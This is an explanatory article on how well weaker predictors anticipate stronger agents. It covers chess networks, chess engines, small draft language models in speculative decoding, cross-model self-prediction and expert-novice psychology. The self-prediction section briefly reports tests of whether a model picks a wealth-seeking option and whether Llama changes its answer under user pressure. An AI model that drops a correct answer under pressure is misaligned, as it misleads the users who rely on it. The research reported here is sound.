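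Next they retrained only the network's last layer, which turns the internal state into a move. On positions held back from training, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. From the second-lowest rating band upward, a layer retrained on one concept did worse than the original on positions about other concepts, so it had mostly learned to act on information about that concept already in the network, rather than to play better chess in general.

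A human novice who misses a threat may not have noticed it at all. Maia-2 set to a novice's rating is therefore a fair stand-in for the moves novices play, but a poor one for what they could work out with more time or a hint. In Xu and colleagues' terms, its predictive family is larger than the novice's. This objection applies less to the original 1100 network, which never saw a strong player's game, but that network was not limited by its size either. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela, whose architecture they borrowed, from random moves to superhuman strength. The 1100 network plays like a weak player because they trained it to copy weak players. It measures how well weak players' habits predict strong play, which is close to the question here, though not identical.

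### Strong programs as predictors of people

Being better at chess is not enough to predict a player's moves well. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. They weakened it in the usual way, by limiting how many moves ahead it could search, and made 15 versions with depths from 1 to 15. These versions matched human moves between 33 and 41 per cent of the time. Every Maia network predicted human moves more accurately than every Stockfish version at every rating level from 1100 to 1900.

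Weakening Stockfish to a human's level did not make its moves more like that human's. The version that looked one move ahead matched at most 39.1 per cent of players' moves, compared with 35.4 per cent at depth 5 and 41.1 per cent at depth 15. Every version, including those weak enough for ordinary players to beat, was best at predicting the strongest players in the test. Stockfish's strongest setting is therefore the best one for predicting a mediocre player's moves, even though it plays far better than that player. The versions at depths 11, 13 and 15 differ considerably in strength but predict people about equally well.

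Leela learns by playing against itself instead of following human rules of thumb, and commentators had described programs of its kind as playing in a more human style. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight versions from different stages of its training. The best matched 46 per cent of human moves, more than Stockfish did, but each version's accuracy hardly changed with the level of the player. One of the stronger versions matched 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

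The most direct evidence that greater skill at chess doesn't always bring better predictions of human moves comes from Maia. Looking ahead is a large part of what makes programs like Leela strong, but when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let a Maia network look ahead briefly before guessing a player's move, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Knowing good moves, however, helps more in predicting stronger players. In the table, Stockfish at depth 15 matches 36.9 per cent of the bottom group's moves and 44.6 per cent of the top group's, which agrees with Regan and Haworth's finding that stronger players choose an engine's preferred move more often. Leela's strongest version, trained without any human games, matches 47.8 per cent of the Master players' moves, while the 1100 network, trained on 12 million human games, matches 45.9 per cent. With a skill gap that large, knowing good moves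 is already slightly more useful for prediction than knowing what weak humans play. Both networks' match rates are well below that of the network trained on near-peers.

### Obvious moves and bad moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also split the results by type of position. They used Stockfish's evaluations to estimate the chance of winning after each move, then measured the gap between the best move and the second best. Every Maia and Leela network predicts more accurately as this gap grows. When only one move is good, it is often obvious, such as taking back a piece. The networks do worse when two moves are about equally good, but a wrong guess then usually matters little. Maia's lead over Leela is about the same whether the gap is large or small, so learning from human games also helps with choices that are not obvious.

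The networks are also most accurate at predicting good moves and least accurate at predicting serious mistakes. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because people try to avoid mistakes, so the ones they do make are more random.

Two effects may explain the table. A stronger target makes fewer mistakes, so it is easier to predict for anyone able to find good moves, but it also finds more good moves that a weak predictor would miss, so it is harder for that predictor. For Stockfish only the first effect matters much, and its accuracy rises steadily as the target gets stronger. For the 1100 network the second dominates, and its accuracy falls. Both effects matter for the 1500 network, whose accuracy goes from 50.8 per cent to 52.6 and back to 50.8. If this explanation is right, whether accuracy rises or falls as the target gets stronger depends on the predictor's level as well as on the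 size of the gap. A moderately good player might find someone a little better than themselves slightly easier to predict than someone a little worse.

These accuracy figures don't show why a strong player sees moves that a weaker one doesn't consider, which is a question about what expertise consists of.

### What the best predictor still misses

Maia-3, the largest of three networks that Monroe and colleagues trained on Lichess blitz games from 2023 to 2025, has the highest accuracy so far. It correctly predicts 57.1 per cent of moves on a set of 884,049 positions from 2022 blitz games, compared with 52.0 per cent for Maia-2 and a previous record of 55.9 per cent. Maia-2 averaged 53.3 per cent in its own tests, but those used other positions, and accuracies are comparable only within the same set. Monroe and colleagues found that the improvement over earlier networks grew with the players'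 ratings, so strong players had looked unpredictable partly because the earlier networks were worse at predicting them.

Maia-3 still fails to predict 42.9 per cent of moves. A gap in ability does not explain these errors, because the model was trained on games from players of all strengths and receives both players' ratings.

Some of the remaining error is due to chance. Tang and colleagues point out that even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. If 57 of 100 equally rated players would capture, 25 would retreat and 18 would advance a pawn, the best guess is a capture, which will be wrong for 43 of them. Top-choice accuracy therefore can't exceed the most popular move's share, averaged over positions. The same limit applies to predicting a machine's moves. Monroe and colleagues also trained networks to reproduce the moves Leela makes in games against itself,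 and there too they put the highest possible accuracy well below 100 per cent, because Leela's self-play involves some randomness and many positions have several best moves.

Another part is information about the individual. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a program can identify a player from a handful of their games, and that further training on one person's games improves predictions of that person's moves. Two players with the same rating may reliably choose different moves in the same position, and a predictor that has only the rating will treat the difference as noise. Recent positions also help. Giving the network the last seven positions as well as the current one raised its accuracy substantially, but going back 31 positions did not improve it significantly further. Players follow plans, and their previous moves reveal those plans, though apparently only over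 a short stretch.

The rest is due to the network's own failings. Monroe and colleagues trained networks with 5, 23 and 79 million adjustable parameters, which reached 55.4, 56.6 and 57.1 per cent. Making the network about 4.6 times larger added 1.2 points, and making it about 3.4 times larger again added 0.5. Diminishing gains like these would be expected near a ceiling, though a different design could still do better, as this one did.

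To measure the ceiling directly, one would need positions that many players of the same level had faced, and would count how often they made the most popular move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected some such positions, each reached by hundreds of people, for a different purpose: to test whether a network could predict if many of those people would make a mistake. But the most popular positions will tend to come early in the game, and the ceiling could be quite different in a middlegame that nobody has seen before.

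### People guessing a master's moves

Psychologists have given a similar task to human players. *A psychometric analysis of chess expertise* (van der Maas and Wagenmakers, 2005) introduced the Amsterdam Chess Test, which has five parts. Four test how well players find the best move in prepared positions, their memory for positions, their verbal knowledge of chess and their motivation. The fifth, predict-a-move, uses positions from a single game between two strong players, Liss and Hector. The participant sees a position, guesses the next move, learns what was actually played, and goes on to the next position. According to bjbalas (2024) in *Science of Chess*, a cognitive scientist's blog, the test includes this part because prepared positions usually have one move that stands out, as in a puzzle, whereas positions in a real game often have several decent moves with different merits.

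At a tournament in 1998, 259 Dutch players spent about an hour on the test between rounds. Van der Maas and Wagenmakers compared their scores with their official ratings. According to bjbalas, the scores correlated fairly well with ratings over a ten-year period centred on 1998, though the correlation varied considerably in strength between parts of the test. A factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind scores, found a single factor on which all the main tasks depended. Players who were good at following the master game therefore also tended to be good at finding the best move in prepared positions.

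This agrees with the third column of the table, where the target stays the same and better predictors guess more of its moves. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because a correlation with rating shows only that higher-rated players tended to guess better. The correlation can be high whether a 400-point difference adds two correct guesses or ten. All the positions also come from one game, so a participant who understood that opening would have an advantage throughout. Participants learned the real move after each guess, so they could correct a mistaken idea of where the game was going. Like the Maia tests, the task measures prediction one move at a time with constant correction, not forecasts of the whole game.

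Van der Maas and Wagenmakers found that counting speed as well as correctness brought the test scores closer to the ratings, particularly on easy items. This fits with what the networks do on obvious moves. Presumably nearly everyone gets the easy items right, so correctness alone does little to distinguish stronger players from weaker ones. A weak player can guess a master's move on these items as well as a strong player can, but takes longer.

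## Weaker programs guessing the choices of stronger ones

Comparing human players never isolates the gap in ability, because they also differ in style, memory and concentration. Comparing programs comes closer. An engineer can run one chess engine at two search depths and change nothing else, or compare a small language model with a larger one from the same family. In both cases, people have measured how often the weaker program makes the same choice as the stronger one, though mostly for reasons other than studying predictability.

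### Chess engines at different strengths

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also recorded how often each pair of programs chose the same move in positions from the Lichess games they had used to test the Maia networks. If we treat the weaker program's choice as its guess at the stronger one's, the share of identical choices is its top-choice accuracy.

The table gives this share for two strong targets, Stockfish at search depth 15 and the strongest Leela. Depth is counted in plies, and a ply is one move by one side. Leela's numbers are internal ratings that only rank its versions against each other, so they cannot be compared with Lichess ratings.

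| Same move chosen (%) | Stockfish, depth 15 | Leela 3200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 69 | 47 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 63 | 46 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 47 | 41 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 45 | 47 |
| Leela 2700 | 40 | 62 |
| Leela 2200 | 35 | 48 |
| Leela 1600 | 28 | 36 |
| Leela 1000 | 23 | 28 |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 46 | 63 |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 42 | 57 |
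| The other strong engine | 47 | 47 |

Among the versions of Stockfish, accuracy drops from 69 to 47 per cent as the predictor's depth falls from 11 to 5, and hardly changes at lower depths. The depth-1 version matches the depth-5 version in only 48 per cent of positions, so it predicts a slightly deeper search about as badly as a much deeper one. This levelling off is the closest thing to a threshold in the table, but accuracy remains about nine times that of random guessing. Even at depth 1, Stockfish applies evaluation rules developed by human experts, which are presumably enough to find the stronger version's move in many positions.

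Leela's accuracy doesn't level off in the same way. Each version below 2700 agrees with the strongest one about three-quarters as often as the next stronger version does. Leela's training starts from random play, and the early versions are still close to it, so the weakest predictors have less skill to draw on.

The two strongest engines, Stockfish at depth 15 and the strongest Leela, choose the same move in only 47 per cent of positions. Leela therefore predicts Stockfish only as well as Stockfish at depth 5 does. Searching deeper does not help Stockfish predict Leela, since it matches 47 per cent of Leela's moves at both depth 1 and depth 15. The Maia network that copies 1100-rated players matches 57 per cent, and the one that copies 1900-rated players matches 63 per cent, slightly more than Leela's own next version. Resembling the target helped these predictors more than playing well did.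 Maia borrowed Leela's architecture, which may explain part of this, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did not test whether it does.

Two strong engines can disagree on half their moves and still score equally well against an opponent, as long as their differing choices are equally good on average.

Agreement between two programs is also the same in both directions, so the table cannot show whether a stronger program is harder to predict than a weaker one. The difference appears once a program can do more than assume the other will choose the same move it would. An engine searching to depth 15 completes a depth-5 search on the way, so it could record that result and predict the depth-5 version almost perfectly. The depth-5 version could predict the depth-15 version this way only by searching to depth 15 itself, which would make it equally strong.

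### Searching one ply deeper

Chess programmers had already studied the smallest gap in search depth, a single ply. Deeper search can improve an engine's play only in positions where it changes the chosen move, so they wanted to know how often that happens. In *Crafty Goes Deep*, Hyatt and Newborn (1997) tested Hyatt's program Crafty on 347 positions and concluded that play should keep improving significantly as searches get deeper. Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought, in *DarkThought Goes Deep*.

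Engines of this type search to one ply, then two, then three, and have a best move after each step. Heinz's *Experimental Results* (1999) describes how he searched 343 distinct positions to 14 plies each and noted at every step whether the best move had changed. He also extracted the same data from Crafty's published results. The search one ply shallower can be treated as the predictor, so that each change of best move counts as a wrong guess.

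Heinz published the counts by stage of the game, in *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, *Experimental Results for the Middlegame Positions* and *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions*. Added together, they give these rates of change:

- at depth 3, 40 per cent for DarkThought and 37 per cent for Crafty;
- at depth 8, 25 and 22 per cent;
- at depth 14, 14 and 15 per cent.

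Averaged over depths 11 to 14, each program changed its move in 16 per cent of positions, so a predictor that searched one ply less would have been right 84 per cent of the time. A gap of one ply therefore reduces accuracy less when both searches are deep. But by then the programs' rate of changing moves was falling only slowly, and Heinz found no conclusive evidence that it would keep falling beyond 14 plies.

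An extra ply of search also makes less difference when fewer pieces are on the board. Between depths 9 and 14, DarkThought changed its move at about 20 per cent of steps in openings and middlegames and 15 per cent in the remaining positions, which were mostly endgames. For Crafty, the figures were 20 per cent in openings, 17 in middlegames and 13 in the rest.

Heinz also checked whether each new best move was a "fresh idea", one that the program had not put first at any shallower depth. Across depths, 30 to 50 per cent of the new best moves were fresh. Many of the others were returns to an earlier first choice, which typically happen when several good moves have nearly equal scores. At depth 14, only 16 of DarkThought's 343 choices and 21 of Crafty's were fresh.

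By the same counts, if the predictor lists every move that has been its favourite at any depth up to 13, the list averages 2.8 moves for DarkThought and 2.7 for Crafty, and it contains the depth-14 choice 95 and 94 per cent of the time, respectively. A predictor slightly weaker than its target can therefore miss the exact move fairly often, even though the target seldom chooses a move the predictor has never preferred.

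A program searching deeper sometimes returns to a move it preferred earlier, which also slows the build-up of a predictor's errors. If a predictor lost 16 per cent of its accuracy with each extra ply and never regained any, it would be right only 50 per cent of the time after four plies. But Stockfish at depth 11 chooses the same move as it does at depth 15 in 69 per cent of cases. Stockfish is a much later program and was tested on different positions, so these returns probably explain only part of the difference.

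### How a small language model drafts for a large one

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Large models are slow at this. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) sped them up by having a small model, called the draft model, guess ahead for the large one, called the target. If we treat each token as a word, one round works as follows.

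1. The draft model writes the next few words, say five, and the program records the probability q that it gave each one.
2. The target model runs once and gives its own probability p for each of those words in its place.
3. The program goes through the words in order. It keeps a word if p is at least as large as q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q.
4. At the first rejection it discards the rest of the draft. It then draws a replacement from the words to which the target gave more probability than the draft model did, in proportion to the excess. If every word passes, the target adds one more.

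The finished text has exactly the same probability distribution as text the target model writes alone. With T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, the method made text generation two to three times as fast.

In an invented example, the text so far is "The jury found the defendant", and the target gives "guilty" 60 per cent, "not" 30 and "innocent" 10. The draft model gives them 50, 20 and 30. If it drafts "guilty" or "not", the program always keeps the word, because the target gives both a higher probability than the draft model does. If it drafts "innocent", which happens 30 per cent of the time, the program keeps it one time in three. The program therefore keeps the drafted word 50 + 20 + 10 = 80 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent of cases, it replaces "innocent" with "guilty" or "not", with equal chance. "Guilty" thus appears 50 + 10 = 60 per cent of the time, just as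 it would if the target were writing alone.

In general, the chance that a drafted word passes, called the acceptance rate, is

α = Σ q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = Σ min(p(x), q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible words x. It is the amount of probability that the two forecasts have in common. *TVP* (2026) states the same result as 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. If the two forecasts are identical, α is 1, and if they have no word in common, it is 0.

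α therefore measures how predictable the target is to the draft model, but it differs from the chance of guessing the next word. In the example, the best single guess is "guilty", which the target, drawing its word at random, chooses only 60 per cent of the time. If the draft model guessed by drawing a word of its own, the two draws would match 39 per cent of the time. α is higher, at 80 per cent, because the program lets the draft influence which word appears.

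The acceptance rate has an advantage over top-choice accuracy as a measure of a gap, because a draft model identical to its target would score 100 per cent, however random the target's choices were, whereas even a perfect forecaster of human chess moves would miss some by chance. Any shortfall therefore reflects a difference between the two models, though not necessarily one of ability. Like the agreement between engines, the rate is the same whichever model does the guessing.

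Some systems instead always take the target's most likely word. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that these systems accept a drafted word only if it matches that word. The acceptance rate is then how often the two models have the same top choice. In the example it would be 100 per cent, since both models put "guilty" first.

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), the total variation distance measured on fixed text predicted acceptance during actual writing with an average error of about 1 per cent. It predicted how often the two models' top choices differ with an error of about 4 per cent. A formula based on the draft model's extra log loss, calibrated on a broad collection of text, was off by 17 to 44 per cent when predicting how often the top choices differ. Unlike log loss, acceptance depends only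 on how much probability the draft model misplaces.

### Acceptance rates across gaps in size

*Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (Bozorgkhoo and Molybog, 2026) reports acceptance for 130 pairs of draft and target models, measured on a set of everyday situations for the models to continue. The table gives some of the results for two model families, Meta's OPT and Alibaba's Qwen1.5. The numbers in the names are parameter counts, in millions (M) or billions (B).

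| Acceptance rate (%) | Draft: OPT-125M | Draft: OPT-2.7B | Draft: Qwen1.5-0.5B | Draft: Qwen1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: OPT-13B | 60 | 68 | 65 | 67 |
| Target: OPT-30B | 68 | 74 | 72 | 75 |
| Target: OPT-66B | 71 | 78 | 76 | 79 |
| Target: Qwen1.5-14B | 60 | 67 | 68 | 73 |
| Target: Qwen1.5-32B | 58 | 66 | 66 | 71 |
| Target: Qwen1.5-72B | 59 | 67 | 66 | 71 |
| Target: Qwen1.5-110B | 52 | 60 | 59 | 64 |

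A better draft model predicts every target more accurately. Replacing OPT-125M with OPT-2.7B, which is about 22 times larger, raises acceptance by 7 or 8 points in every row. Making the target stronger has no consistent effect. The smallest Qwen model's acceptance falls from 68 to 59 per cent as its target grows from 28 to 220 times its size, but every draft model in the table predicts OPT-66B better than OPT-13B, even though OPT-66B is stronger. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog found that the target's quality had a weak and inconsistent influence overall, and they could predict acceptance mainly from the draft model's quality.

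The largest gap in the OPT family is between OPT-125M and OPT-66B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters. Their perplexities on this text were 29.8 and 14.6, so the larger model is about one bit per word better at predicting human writing. Even so, 71 per cent of the words the smaller model drafts pass. All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the rates might be quite different for the strongest current models.

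Much cruder predictors also get some words right. Leviathan and colleagues tried using a lookup table as a draft model for T5-XXL, which was translating English into German. The table chose each word from the previous word alone and had no access to the English sentence, but its acceptance rate was about 20 per cent.

A difference in kind between the two programs seems to hinder prediction less for language models than for chess engines. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters has an acceptance rate of 74 per cent with Meta's LLaMa3-70B as its target, and 71 per cent with Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size from its own family. One likely reason is that language models learn from broadly similar collections of human writing, whereas Stockfish relies on expert rules and Leela on self-play.

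Draft models improve further when they have access to the target's internal workings. In *Scaling Laws for Speculative Decoding*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave their draft models the target's hidden states, the numbers it computes before choosing a word. The draft models could also propose several continuations at once, and only one had to match the target's choice, so the result is closer to coverage. The average number of words accepted per round rose from 5.13 to 5.43 as the draft model's training text grew from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens, with little gain after 50 billion. Adding layers to the draft model helped more, by about 0.74 words per round for each tenfold increase. Without these aids, a draft model would need the target to accept each proposed word at least 80 per cent of the time to average five words per round.

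### From the next word to the whole answer

Some drafted words are much easier to guess than others, so runs of easy words pass together and the rejections fall mostly on the hard ones. In slides from 2023, Leviathan and colleagues give the example of translating a Hebrew sentence as "The president was Barack Obama". "Obama" is easy to guess from "Barack", while the earlier part takes some knowledge of Hebrew. If each word passed independently, at an acceptance rate of 71 per cent, the chance of ten in a row passing would be about 3 per cent.

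In speculative decoding with long drafts and an acceptance rate of 71 per cent, the small model supplies roughly seven words in ten, yet the text is exactly as good as what the large model would write alone. The large model's whole advantage in quality therefore comes from the other three words in ten, as we would expect from the copying argument.

A draft model always continues from text that the target model has accepted. Suppose a large model solves a math problem with an unusual substitution followed by routine algebra. A small model that would never have produced the substitution can still draft most of the algebra after it. The acceptance rate would be high even though the small model had not predicted how the problem would be solved. It can also understate how well the small model predicts the large one, because the two may word the same solution differently.

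*Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) found that, with independently trained draft models, acceptance did not decline over the length of long chains of thought, the step-by-step working that some models write before they answer. A small model can thus guess a large one's choices as well late in a long argument as early on, as long as it sees each step as it comes.

### Models trained to predict another model's behaviour

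In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked one language model what another would do in a situation neither had yet responded to. They were looking for introspection, which they defined as knowledge a model has about itself that another model could not get from the first one's training data. If a model has such knowledge, it should predict itself better than a stronger model can after studying its behaviour.

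The questions asked about properties of the target model's short responses. For example, the target might have to continue a sequence of animals, and the predictor had to give the second character of its answer. Other questions asked whether the target's next number would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. Binder and colleagues trained each predictor on 30,000 examples of the target's behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. Predictors had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

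GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama 70B's answers correctly 31.8 per cent of the time, while Llama predicted its own 48.5 per cent of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers correctly 36.6 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted its own 49.4 per cent of the time. The two targets differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that a stronger model is harder to predict than a weaker one. Both models predicted each other poorly. By comparison, GPT-4o scored 32.6 per cent on itself before any training, which is roughly what a predictor would get by always giving the most common answer.

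Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 training examples, so more data did not close the gap. They suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out its response and then identifying the property it was asked about. Another model cannot do this, because it would work out its own response instead.

An experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training gives some support to this idea. Although the altered model was not shown any predictions about its new behaviour, its own predictions matched that behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

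These are mostly arbitrary choices, such as which animal to name next, and general ability helps little in guessing them. They resemble the preferences of two equally rated chess players who reliably choose different good moves. Models lost their advantage in predicting themselves when the behaviour followed a more general pattern. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer under pressure, for example when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o predicted it correctly 76.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

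Self-prediction also failed for longer responses. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their own response. If models predict themselves by working out the response internally, a whole story is probably too much to work out before answering. In these cases, even a predictor with exactly the target's ability could not predict the result without producing it.

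## What experts see that novices do not

Tests on chess networks, engines and language models measure how often a weaker predictor gets a stronger agent's choice wrong, but they show little about why. Psychologists have looked for the reasons in people by asking experts and novices to think aloud, sort problems into groups, or name the first move that comes to mind.

A novice can fail to predict an expert's choice in three ways. Suppose a homeowner tries to guess how a surveyor will deal with a damp patch on a bedroom wall.

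- Omission: the surveyor recommends lowering the flower bed outside, and the homeowner never thought of the flower bed.
- Misranking: the homeowner did think of the flower bed, but considered a leaking gutter far more likely.
- Misdescription: the homeowner wonders where water is getting in, while the surveyor recognises that moisture from the room's own air is condensing on a cold wall, and recommends a fan.

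A homeowner who is allowed several guesses will probably include an option they ranked too low, but somebody else has to suggest one they never considered. If the homeowner has misdescribed the problem, even a list with "fan" on it may not help, because nothing in their understanding of the problem favours a fan. In chess, a player can in principle avoid overlooking a move by going through every legal one, though people rarely do.

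### Good moves that never come to mind

Adriaan de Groot (1978), in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, asked why masters find good moves that weaker players overlook. In experiments first published in 1946, he showed players an unfamiliar position and had them think aloud while choosing a move. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated the experiment with one of the same positions and 48 Swiss players, tested in 1986. Each player had up to 30 minutes, and Gobet scored the chosen moves from 0, for a move that loses, to 5, for the one that wins.

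| Averages per player | Grandmasters, 1946 | Experts, 1946 | Masters, 1986 | Experts, 1986 | Class A, 1986 | Class B, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 5 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Quality of chosen move (0–5) | 4.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Positions examined | 35 | 31 | 58 | 58 | 57 | 34 |
| Average depth (plies) | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
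| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 |

"Expert" is a rank just below master. The Swiss groups had average ratings of 2317, 2101, 1903 and 1699.

De Groot's grandmasters and Experts considered similar numbers of first moves and looked about equally far ahead, yet the grandmasters chose much better moves. Their advantage must have come from which moves they considered or how they judged them. The averages don't show whether the Experts never considered the better moves or considered them but judged them worse. However, Gobet printed one player's complete record, and that player clearly never considered a better move.

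This player, rated 2001, thought for 13 minutes, examined 52 positions and considered eight first moves. The winning move was to capture on d5 with a bishop. He repeatedly considered capturing there with a knight, and in some of those lines his bishop captured on d5 one move later, but he never considered starting with the bishop. He chose a pawn move that Gobet scored as 1. Of the 48 players, 33 missed the winning move.

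In the Swiss sample, move quality appeared to fall by about one point for every 200 rating points from Masters down to Class A, then level off. However, with one position and twelve players per level, only the differences between Masters and the two lowest groups are statistically reliable. Masters considered the fewest first moves. The number rose as ratings fell to Class A, then dropped in Class B. Class A players considered twice as many first moves as Masters but chose worse moves, so considering more options did not make up for the ones they missed.

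### Moves that rank too low

A player may consider the right move and reject it because they stop calculating before its benefit appears. If a move gives up a knight and wins back a queen four plies later, someone who stops after two plies sees only the lost knight. In Gobet's sample, the average depth of search rose by about 0.6 plies for every 200 rating points, so a gap of 600 points corresponds to less than one extra move by each side. The deepest line, 23 plies, came from a Class A player. According to Gobet, this player perhaps could not judge the positions he reached and so did not know when to stop.

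Planning depth is hard to measure in chess because the game is very complex. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) therefore studied a different board game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes that game as new and relatively simple. Players looked further ahead as they improved. According to a report in SciTechDaily, they did so because they recognised patterns faster and more accurately, and even a modest amount of practice deepened their planning. That is what one would expect if planning depth grows gradually.

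Misranking can also come from poor judgement of a position, with hardly any looking ahead. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) showed 56 positions for five seconds each to 63 players, ranging from candidate masters, rated 2000 to 2200, to several of the best players in the world. The players marked on a seven-step scale which side stood better and by how much, and their answers were compared with a strong program's. Although all the players were far above average, the weaker ones misjudged positions more, and rating accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the size of their errors.

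Other studies have examined the first move that comes to mind, including *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995). In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), 34 players in three groups, with average ratings of 1659, 2227 and 2506, chose a move quickly, then listed alternatives, and finally picked the one they thought best. The first move they listed was on average better than the second, and the second better than the third. Time pressure did not make the grandmasters' moves worse, but it did affect the other two groups.

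Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the test with 92 weaker players. In each of four positions, players had 15 seconds for a first move, 45 seconds to list others and four minutes to decide. They kept their first move in 37 per cent of cases. The first move was not reliably better than the second, third or fourth. If weaker players' guesses come to mind in no useful order, their first guess at a stronger player's move will often be wrong even when the right move is on their list. The players' final choices included between 11 and 19 different moves in each position.

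Raab and colleagues suggest that trusting one's first idea becomes reliable only at higher levels of skill, but the evidence for such a threshold is thin. The first moves in their sample scored slightly higher than the later ones, though the difference was too small to detect reliably with four positions. An effect that grows gradually with skill would also produce a small difference at lower skill levels.

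Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, tested how much further thought improves players' moves, allowing five minutes per position. According to Chassy and colleagues' summary, stronger players mentioned better first moves, and in complex positions players of all levels tended to improve on their first move. The quality of the first move accounted for 7.8 per cent of the variation in skill and that of the final move for 15.2 per cent, so thinking helped weak players find better moves without bringing them level with the strong ones.

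### Problems described in the wrong terms

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to group 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would be solved, without solving them. Each group was in effect a prediction that one method would solve every problem in it.

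The doctoral students and the undergraduates made almost the same number of groups, averaging 8.4 and 8.6 respectively, and when asked to sort the problems again, both did it almost the same way as before. But they shared only five of the 20 distinct labels they gave their groups. The undergraduates grouped problems that contained the same objects, such as rotating discs or blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems that could be solved with the same law, such as the conservation of energy or Newton's second law, even when they looked nothing alike.

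To check this, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. One undergraduate made a group he described as "Always a block of some mass hanging down". Two of its four problems needed force analysis and two needed energy conservation, so predicting one of these methods for the whole group would have been wrong for half of it. He also labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because their wording mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum.

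The consequences are clearest in a problem about how far a falling block compresses a spring. A physicist considered energy conservation as soon as she read that the block was dropped. By the end, she was equating the block's energy at the top with the energy stored in the spring. A novice connected falling with the formula for weight and the spring with the formula for its force, and set the two formulas equal because both contained a force.

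The novice's equation gives the compression at which the spring would just hold the block up, and it does not include the height of the fall. For a block weighing 10 newtons that falls one metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the novice's answer is 1 centimetre, while the energy method gives about 15 centimetres. He left out the energy method only because he saw the problem as one about forces, so a longer list of formulas for springs and falling bodies would not have helped him.

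Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight experts, who were graduate students, to circle the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty. The experts nearly always circled a subset of the words the novices circled, but they inferred more from them. For example, they concluded from a phrase about ignoring friction that no external force acted, and hence that momentum was conserved. In Xu and colleagues' terms, both groups had the same information, but the experts could use more of it.

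There were signs that sorting changed gradually with training. A fourth-year physics student sorted partly by law and partly by object, making separate groups for "Force problems that involve springs" and force problems on inclined planes. A graduate student sorted by law but put four problems under the wrong one, and a professor disagreed with the intended answer once. These results come from one person at each stage, and the professor had already spent time thinking about how to solve the problems. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that even experts, who judged mostly by the underlying principle, did clearly worse when problems looked alike.

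### What a novice could see with more time

How much a novice could anticipate by thinking longer depends partly on what makes experts good, which researchers have long disputed. Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, trace one side of the dispute to William Chase and Herbert Simon, who in 1973 tested players' memory for positions seen for a few seconds. Strong players remembered far more than weak ones, but their advantage almost vanished when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that experts store familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and that recognising a chunk brings suitable moves and plans to mind.

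On this account, novices overlook good moves because they lack the chunks that would suggest them, and another hour at the board will not add many. Computer simulations of chess memory suggest that reaching grandmaster level takes 300,000 chunks or more. Forming each chunk takes 8 seconds in the simulation, so forming 300,000 would take about 670 hours, even if the learner spent no time looking for useful patterns.

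The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that Chase and Simon had underrated search, and that de Groot had compared too few players to detect differences in how deeply they searched. If strong players are better mainly because they calculate more, a patient novice with a notebook could work out much of what a master sees.

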